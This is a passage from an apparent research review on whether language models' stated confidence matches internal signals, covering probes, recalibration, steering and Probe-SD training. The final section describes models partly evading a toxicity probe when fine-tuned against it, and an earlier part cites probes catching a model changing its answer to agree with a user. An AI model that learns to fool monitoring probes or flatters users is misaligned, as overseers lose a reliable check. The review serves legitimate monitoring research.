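where h is the final activation after rescaling and u is the difference between the output vectors for the two words. The model answers YES whenever m is positive. For this model, m was positive on every problem, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. But it was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones.

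| Method | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Logit difference, with a fitted threshold | 0.887 | 81.0% |
| Four worked examples in the prompt | 0.893 | 81.4% |
| Linear probe at layer 18 | 0.964 | 89.8% |

The researchers fitted the threshold and the probe on 29 of 30 logical structures and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for every structure. Moving the single threshold closed 31 percentage points of the 40-point gap between the model's accuracy and the probe's. Setting the threshold at the median of m worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid. The worked examples seem to have helped in the same way, because they moved the average of m almost exactly to the threshold and mostly kept the problems in the same order.

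The probe's AUROC was still 0.077 higher than the logit difference's for this model, and about 0.01 higher for the 4B and 8B models. Only the probe had learned from labelled examples, so even this small lead may not come from information missing from the output.

Part of the probe's signal comes from the conclusion alone. A probe scored 0.817 without the premises, perhaps because many invalid conclusions sound implausible. When the researchers swapped the roles of two things in a sentence, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the model must have compared the conclusion with the premises in those cases.

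Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions. For a 4B model, ten simple features of the written answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the activations. These models often failed by writing fragments, so their errors were visible in the text.

The threshold result is about yes-or-no answers to artificial problems, and stated percentages may fail in ways that a new threshold can't fix.

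### Is post-training to blame?

Training a model to be a helpful assistant could teach it to sound sure, since people may prefer confident answers. In Miao and Ungar's experiments, the average stated confidence of instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama was about 88%, compared with 66% and 45% for the base versions on MATH. Miao and Ungar don't say whether the base and instruction-tuned versions answered the same questions, and Mistral's average hardly differed between the two versions.

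But the gap between probes and answers also appears in models without this training. Miao and Ungar's probe results come from a base model. The base version of Villuri and colleagues' 0.6B model also answered YES almost every time, with an average logit difference 2.6 standard deviations above zero, while the base 4B model had almost no bias. Post-training can't have created the 0.6B model's bias, but it may have increased it. Villuri and colleagues used a different prompt format for the base models, so they could not reliably measure how the bias changed after post-training.

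Post-training can also change the activations. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on several kinds of true and false statements detected when Llama 70B changed its answer to agree with a user. Their AUROC was 0.74 in the base model but 0.62 in the chat version. A joint probe still worked in the chat version, so the information was still readable, but along a different direction.

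### Information from the probe's labels

A probe can predict a model's errors even if the model has no estimate of its own accuracy. For instance, a probe that detects only the question type can be perfectly calibrated. It detects the type from the activations, and training on answers the researcher has marked right or wrong fits its predictions to the model's accuracy on each type.

To test for this, researchers could give the model the same information by putting some of its earlier answers, marked right or wrong, into the prompt before asking for its confidence. If its ratings then matched the probe's, the model had lacked the marks rather than a way to express its assessment. If the ratings stayed poor, the model might be failing to use the marks or to read its own activations, and researchers would need an intervention to tell which.

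The logit difference in the yes-or-no experiment is strong evidence of knowledge because it ranked the conclusions using only the model's own output weights, without any training on labels. Training labels determine the direction of accuracy probes like Miao and Ungar's, so these probes don't offer the same assurance.

### When is it fair to say that a model knows?

Villuri and colleagues define knowledge as the degree to which a linear probe can predict the right verdict from an activation. This makes knowledge measurable, but it also counts a model as knowing how likely it is to fail when its activations reveal only the question type. A stricter definition would also require the information to influence something the model does, such as its answer, its rating or its decision to abstain. The two definitions can give different results. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, steering along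 directions specific to one kind of truth made the model favour correct answers, but steering along the direction shared by all kinds slightly reduced performance.

Even if a model uses the signal, a correctness probe may be reading the model's own assessment of its answer, which can be wrong. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors, then judged whether each answer was correct. Lu read the activation at the last token of the answer, before the request for a judgement, and kept only answers for which the model made its yes-or-no judgement with at least 70% confidence.

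Answers that the model misjudges help show whether a direction represents correctness or the model's judgement. A direction that represents correctness should score correct answers that the model rejects above wrong answers that it endorses, while one that represents the model's judgement should do the reverse.

Lu built a difference-in-means probe using only correctness labels from one subject and tested it on the other. For all four models, and in both directions of transfer, the probe tended to score wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected, with an AUROC between 0.567 and 0.874 for that ordering. The probe would usually have looked successful on ordinary data, because models mostly endorse correct answers and reject wrong ones.

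Lu then separated the two properties. The correctness direction T is the average difference between correct and wrong answers, with endorsed and rejected answers weighted equally. The judgement direction J is the average difference between endorsed and rejected answers, weighted equally by correctness. If B is the average activation for rejected correct answers and C is the average for endorsed wrong ones, then B − C = T − J, and the difference between their average scores along T is

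T·(B − C) = ‖T‖² − T·J

If the two directions were orthogonal, this would be positive and T would tend to rank the correct answers higher. But T ranked them lower in seven of eight cases, even on held-out questions from the same subject. This suggests that T·J is larger than ‖T‖², so the two directions must overlap considerably. Miao and Ungar describe separate directions for correctness and the model's judgement at the end of the prompt, but the directions don't seem to be separate at the end of an answer.

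These conflict cases undermine the idea that a model "knows" its answer is wrong even while endorsing it. When the probe also gives the wrong answer a high score, the activations provide no evidence that the model recognises its error. However, the cases are a small and unusual selection, and they don't show that correctness probes pick up only the model's judgement.

### Compatibility with a rich evaluation

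Kumaran and colleagues concluded that Gemma's stated confidence reflects a rich evaluation of the answer, while Miao and Ungar describe stated confidence as detached from accuracy. The two conclusions are compatible because Kumaran and colleagues use "rich" to mean that token probabilities explain little of the rating, which can still be inaccurate.

The studies also asked the models different things and read different tokens:

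| Study | What the model rates or judges | Token read | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and Ungar | Its chance of solving a problem, before trying | Last token of the prompt | Accuracy and confidence probes have a cosine below 0.04 |
| Kumaran and colleagues | An answer in the prompt | Newline after the answer | Activations predict the rating far better than token probabilities do |
| Lu | Whether its answer is correct | Last token of the answer | Correctness directions often follow the model's judgement |

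Miao and Ungar's model could only predict how well it would answer, while Gemma 3 27B could assess a finished answer. Gemma is also larger and instruction-tuned, whereas Miao and Ungar's cosines come from a 7B base model.

Prompt wording could also explain some of the disagreement. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that stated confidence changes with the phrasing of the prompt, although most benchmarks use only one template. Even within Miao and Ungar's paper, Llama's average confidence on MMLU without steering is 48.5% in one experiment and 18.7% in another, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

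Later work on Gemma suggests that the evaluation after an answer might measure whether the model would give that answer to a user more than whether the answer is correct. Kumaran had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then decide in a separate step whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, the rating predicted that decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average.

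A gap like this could arise even if the rating were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model withheld every answer with a rating below some threshold, the rating would predict its decisions perfectly and correctness less well. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the rating that token probability could explain. In the models that answered without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). So part of the rating seems to reflect how willing the model is to stand by its answer, whether or not that answer is right.

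In Gemma 4 31B, a probe at the token after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Some difference is expected because the decision depends on the model's own processing, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not have learned. The result still fits Lu's finding that activations after an answer reflect the model's judgement more than its accuracy.

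Researchers could test whether position or prompt explains the disagreement by using the same model and questions throughout. They would ask for a rating before the answer in some runs and after it in others, and read activations at the end of the question, the end of the answer, the newline and the final colon. If accuracy scores and confidence scores became more correlated once the answer was available, the earlier separation would be specific to forecasts. If the correlation stayed low at every token, the two signals would be separate more generally.

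## Can the internal signal be used to correct stated confidence?

Probes can help correct stated confidence. Researchers have used them to steer a model while it rates its confidence and to train a model to state better-calibrated numbers. But showing the probe's score next to the answer is often at least as accurate as either correction, because both get their information from the probe.

### Recalibrating the stated number

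The simplest correction ignores the activations and converts each stated percentage into another one. Isotonic regression learns the conversion from answers that someone has already graded. If pᵢ is the stated confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it finds the function g that minimises

Σᵢ (g(pᵢ) − yᵢ)²

among all functions that never decrease. It starts with the share of right answers at each stated value. Whenever a higher value has a lower share than the value below it, the method merges the two and gives both their combined share. In this example, a model gives ten answers at each of four levels:

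| Stated confidence | Right answers | Recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| 80% | 5 of 10 | 45% |
| 90% | 4 of 10 | 45% |
| 100% | 9 of 10 | 90% |

Recalibration lowers the ECE on these answers from 0.325 to 0. But because g never decreases, it can't move an answer above another that the model rated higher. It can only change the ranking by creating ties, as it does for 80% and 90%. The ties change AUROC slightly, from 0.71 to 0.73. If the model states 90% for both a right answer and a wrong one, recalibration gives both 45%.

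In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested recalibration on Qwen3-14B, which reasons in writing before it answers. They fitted the recalibration on TriviaQA, where the model got 73% right, and applied it unchanged to three other factual datasets, where the model got 26% right on average. They also trained a linear probe on about 10,000 graded TriviaQA answers, using the activation at the last token before the answer.

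| Source of confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Probe | 0.014 | 0.948 | 0.062 | 0.795 |

Recalibration removed nearly all of the calibration error on TriviaQA but only half on the other datasets, because the same stated percentage went with far fewer right answers on those. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth two-parameter curve, had an expected calibration error of 0.294 on the other datasets. Recalibration therefore works best when new questions resemble the graded ones and the stated numbers already rank answers well, as in the forecasts that Sarfati and colleagues studied.

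### Showing the probe's score

The probe kept most of its calibration on unfamiliar factual questions, and computing its score takes only one weighted sum. Xi and colleagues object that users who receive only text can't run a probe, but a company that runs the model can compute the score and send it with the answer.

A probe can have a low ECE and still be poor at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Qwen got only 7% right. The probe's ECE was 0.089, but its AUROC was 0.670, so it mostly gave low scores without reliably picking out the few right answers.

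A probe has more information if it reads activations after the model answers, but the user then has to wait for the answer. Kale found that an estimate made after the answer takes 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computing as one made before it. Stated confidence also improves once the model has answered. On mathematics, the average ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.21 for the two closed models and from 0.33 to 0.28 for the five open-weight ones. AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for the closed models, but only from 0.59 to 0.62 for the open-weight ones.

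Kale's method, future confidence distillation, is meant to provide some of this benefit before the model answers. He trains a correctness probe on activations from after the answer, then trains a ridge regression to predict the probe's scores from activations before the answer. At test time, the method needs only the question and the regression. The table gives average AUROC for the open-weight models.

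| Questions | Probe before the answer | Distilled predictor | Probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

By these averages, distillation closes 58% of the gap for factual questions, 72% for logic and 53% for mathematics. Kale reports 66%, 58% and 32%, perhaps because he calculated a percentage for each model and then averaged them.

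Distillation probably helps because its targets are less noisy. If a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, the ordinary label is either 0 or 1, while the first probe's score might be 0.65 or 0.75. Distillation can't add information about the answer to activations recorded before the model answers, so with enough data, a probe trained on the ordinary labels should perform as well.

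Kale describes the method as needing few examples because a predictor distilled from 25 examples beat an ordinary probe trained on 25. But the probe that supplied the targets was trained on the full training set, so the distilled predictor indirectly used many more labels. Predictors transferred to other datasets in the same domain, but they transferred much less well from factual questions to mathematics.

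Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, also leave the model unchanged. They ask the model to rate its answer, extract a distribution over possible ratings from several intermediate layers, and report the expected value of the combined distribution. They found that this method was better calibrated than existing ones.

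### Steering the rating

Miao and Ungar use a probe to correct the model's confidence rating while the model generates it. They ask for the solution and the rating in separate passes, because steering the rating made the solutions less accurate when the model gave both in one response.

In the first pass, their accuracy probe estimates how often the model would solve the problem. The researchers recalibrate this estimate with isotonic regression to get a target c. In the second pass, they ask only for a rating and steer with strength α along a direction for stated confidence. To choose α, they first try values from −2 to 2 on validation questions and record the average rating f(α) at each. Each test question then gets the strength that would produce its target on average:

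α = f⁻¹(c)

On MATH, for example, a steering strength of −0.5 lowered Llama's average rating from 45% to 29%, so a problem with a target of 29% would get about that strength. But if the model would have rated this problem at 60% without steering, the same strength might lower the rating only to 44%. The researchers average 50 steered ratings for each question, which reduces random variation but not the error from choosing a strength based on its average effect.

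The table gives the ECE on MATH. SteerConf is a rival method that collects ratings under cautious and confident prompts and combines them.

| Model | Unsteered | SteerConf | Two-stage steering | Reduction from unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

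Miao and Ungar describe the improvement as 4 to 7 times, but their own figures range from 3.4 to 10.6.

The comparison leaves out the probe's recalibrated estimate, which is the number the steering is meant to reproduce. Anyone who can steer the model can also read the probe. Showing the probe's estimate directly would take less work and probably be more accurate, since steering will usually add error. The experiment is more useful as evidence that researchers can control the model's stated confidence question by question.

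The comparison also omits recalibrated ratings. The models were heavily overconfident and probably solved no more than about a third of the problems, so lowering all ratings would have removed much of the ECE. The average gap between a problem's rating and the share of its 50 solutions that were correct is more informative. It fell from 0.20–0.40 to 0.09–0.12, which suggests that the method also adapts to individual problems. A constant rating equal to the average accuracy would be a useful baseline for that measure.

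Steering could correct the confidence a model expresses in words as well as in percentages. Ji, Yu and colleagues, in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025), found that a single direction controls how uncertain a model sounds. This verbal uncertainty correlates only moderately with semantic uncertainty, a measure of how much the meaning of the model's answers varies between samples.

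### Training a model to state the probe's score

Xi and colleagues train a model to state the score itself, so that it no longer needs a probe when it answers. They call the method probe-guided self-distillation, or Probe-SD:

1. The original model answers each of 15,000 TriviaQA questions 20 times, writing out its reasoning and a confidence from 1 to 100.
2. The probe scores every response. A program replaces the stated confidence with that score, both after the answer and in the reasoning.
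3. Another language model checks that the wording fits the new number. It rejects a response that says "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35, for example.
4. The researchers keep at most one response per question and fine-tune the base version of the model on 10,000 of them.

In one response, the model named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture and stated 85% confidence. The right answer was Glasgow. The program lowered the confidence to 66% but left the wrong answer unchanged, so training changes the model's stated confidence without correcting its answers.

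A variant, Probe-SD-Q, uses the probe's average score over all 20 responses to the question. The researchers also trained models on the share of the 20 responses that were right. Another baseline, *ConfTuner* (2025), uses no probe. It computes a Brier score from the model's probabilities for a set of confidence tokens and whether the answer was right, then trains the model to reduce that score.

| Training target for Qwen3-14B | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
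|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sampled answers that were right | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Correctness, with ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Probe's score for the response | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Probe's average score for the question | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

When the researchers trained on the same kind of responses without replacing the numbers, the ECE on the other datasets was 0.522, nearly as high as the original model's. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from the new numbers.

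The original model's probe was still better calibrated on the other datasets, with an ECE of 0.062. On a second model, Ministral 3 8B, Probe-SD-Q had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.089 against 0.100), although the researchers later used a different probe to label its training data.

ConfTuner's results show that a model can learn well-calibrated ratings without a probe. ConfTuner ranked unfamiliar answers better than Probe-SD did. Probe-SD had a lower ECE, but part of that lead may come from starting with the base model, whereas ConfTuner started with the instruction-tuned model. When Probe-SD also started with the instruction-tuned model, its ECE on the other datasets was 0.135 and its AUROC 0.774, both worse than ConfTuner's. However, the difference in ECE is within the margins of error, and Xi and colleagues trained ConfTuner only once.

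ConfTuner trains only the final rating, which can then contradict the reasoning. Among responses that also stated a confidence level during the reasoning, that number differed from the final rating by more than 20 points in 28% of cases for ConfTuner and 0.1% for Probe-SD.

### Why the less accurate label taught better

A model trained on the probe's scores was much better calibrated than one trained on the share of right answers, even though that share was closer to the model's true accuracy. With ten samples per question, the share was typically within 0.08 of true accuracy, while the probe's average was off by about 0.19.

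To find out why, the researchers trained two hybrids. The first ranked questions by their share of right answers but took its values from the probe's scores. Its ECE on the other datasets was 0.233, no better than with the original shares. The second used the probe's ranking with the values of the shares, and its ECE was 0.145. Most of the benefit therefore comes from how the probe ranks questions.

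Questions the model almost never answered correctly accounted for 92% of the difference in Brier score between the model trained on shares and the hybrid with the probe's ranking. On these questions, the model trained on shares stated an average confidence of 29%, and the hybrid stated 18%. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's ranking is easier to learn because it reflects information in the model's activations. A model can only memorise the remaining variation in accuracy question by question, which doesn't help with new questions.

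The choice of training questions may also explain the negative result that *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports for Gemma 3 4B. The targets for the model's stated confidence ranged from 5% when none of ten sampled answers was right to 95% when all were. But the study's preregistered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, which removed most of the questions on which a model should learn to state low confidence.

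### Errors that the correction misses

Probe-SD doesn't detect errors that the model makes consistently. Xi and colleagues repeated the method on MMLU and asked each test question with the options in four different orders. On questions where Qwen chose the same wrong answer in every order, its average stated confidence was 89% and the probe's score was 67%. After the model was trained on the probe's scores, its stated confidence on such questions was still 69%, although it got only 6% of them right.

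The probe also mostly detects which questions the model can answer. Its AUROC fell to 0.650 when ranking answers to the same question. Choosing the most confident of 16 answers to each TriviaQA question gave an accuracy of 77.8%, compared with 78.6% for a majority vote. Weighting each vote by the trained model's confidence gave 79.1%, so the confidence ratings help a little when combined with voting.

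The trained model's ratings can also contradict each other. Probabilities for mutually exclusive answers to one question can't add up to more than 1. The original model's ratings added up to 2.29 on average, and the trained model's to 1.38.

On MATH-500, the probe trained on trivia ranked Qwen's answers well, with an AUROC of 0.864 compared with 0.638 for stated confidence. But its scores were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.398. The model got 94% of the answers right, so if the probe's scores were too low throughout, they averaged about 55%.

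This ranking is far better than the one Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found on GSM8K. Their probe used the activation at the end of the question, while this one used the activation after the model had written out its reasoning and had usually settled on an answer. With so few wrong answers, the result may depend on a small number of hard problems.

Although the probe's scores were badly scaled, the trained model's stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.053 on MATH-500, with an AUROC of 0.872. The low ECE is weak evidence, because a constant rating of 90% would have done as well. The AUROC is better evidence, since a model trained on responses with the original ratings reached only 0.718.

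### Self-knowledge or imitation?

A corrected rating can be useful even if the model has learned nothing about itself. In the steering method, the probe supplies the estimate and the researchers push the rating towards it, so a better rating isn't evidence that the model knows itself better.

The effect of training is harder to interpret, because the trained model might use a signal in its own activations or might have learned which topics and phrases went with low scores. On TriviaQA, the trained model's ratings had a correlation of 0.91 with the probe's scores, but both explanations predict this, and both predict that the probe's ranking is easier to learn than the share of right answers. If the probe mostly detects obscure topics, a model could learn its ranking from the text alone.

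*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) tests the idea that training strengthens a weak confidence signal the model already has. It rewards a stated probability p with 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²

which is highest when p = q, so the model does best by stating its true chance. After training, confidence levels were easier to distinguish in the activations at the token where the model states its rating. But this would also happen if the model had learned to calculate its confidence in a new way.

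Comparing models is a better test. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that a model's estimate of difficulty predicted another model's performance about as well as its own, so the estimate may reflect only general difficulty. Researchers could test Probe-SD the same way, by checking whether the trained model's ratings predict its own accuracy better than they predict the accuracy of another model with similar overall ability.

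*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) examines which signals confidence tracks after training, and how this depends on how similar the test questions are to the training data. The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04, measured on the model's stated confidence, to 0.73, measured on a linear probe trained along with the model. Because the two figures come from different measures of confidence, the increase doesn't show how much the model's stated confidence improved.

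Researchers could test more directly whether the trained model uses an internal signal by swapping activations between confident and doubtful answers, as Kumaran and colleagues did, while leaving the text unchanged. If the model's confidence rating followed the swapped activation more closely after training than before, training would have strengthened the activation's influence on the rating. Even then, the activation might encode how obscure the topic is rather than an assessment of the answer.

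### Does a probe stay valid after training on its scores?

Training on a probe's scores can make the probe less reliable, because the model may learn to change the score without changing the behaviour. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) tested this on models with about a billion parameters. It used supervised fine-tuning on example text and direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour one of two responses.

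After preference training with probes, other probes not used in the training still detected toxicity accurately, and much better than after similar training with an ordinary text classifier. With supervised fine-tuning, the probe had no such advantage over the classifier, and the model partly evaded it. In both cases, newly trained probes detected toxicity well, so the information was still linearly readable, although the old probe could miss some of it.

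*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) examines the same problem for safe and honest behaviour. It compares fixed probes with probes that researchers keep updating during training, and tests whether the property is still detectable afterwards.

Probe-SD creates less training pressure to mislead the probe than these methods do. The probe only supplies numbers for text that the original model has already written, so training doesn't reward the new model for changing its activations to mislead the probe. But fine-tuning can still shift the directions that a probe relies on, as Nabi found for knowledge and reasoning questions. Xi and colleagues' comparisons apply the probe to the original model's answers, so its good calibration there may not hold for the trained model.

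Researchers could check this by applying both the old probe and a newly fitted one to the trained model's activations on new graded questions. If only the new probe worked, the correctness signal would have survived along a different direction. Agreement between the old probe and the trained model's ratings would not be enough, because the model is trained to produce that agreement. On the MMLU questions that Qwen consistently got wrong, the original model's probe scores and the trained model's ratings agreed closely, but both were far too high.
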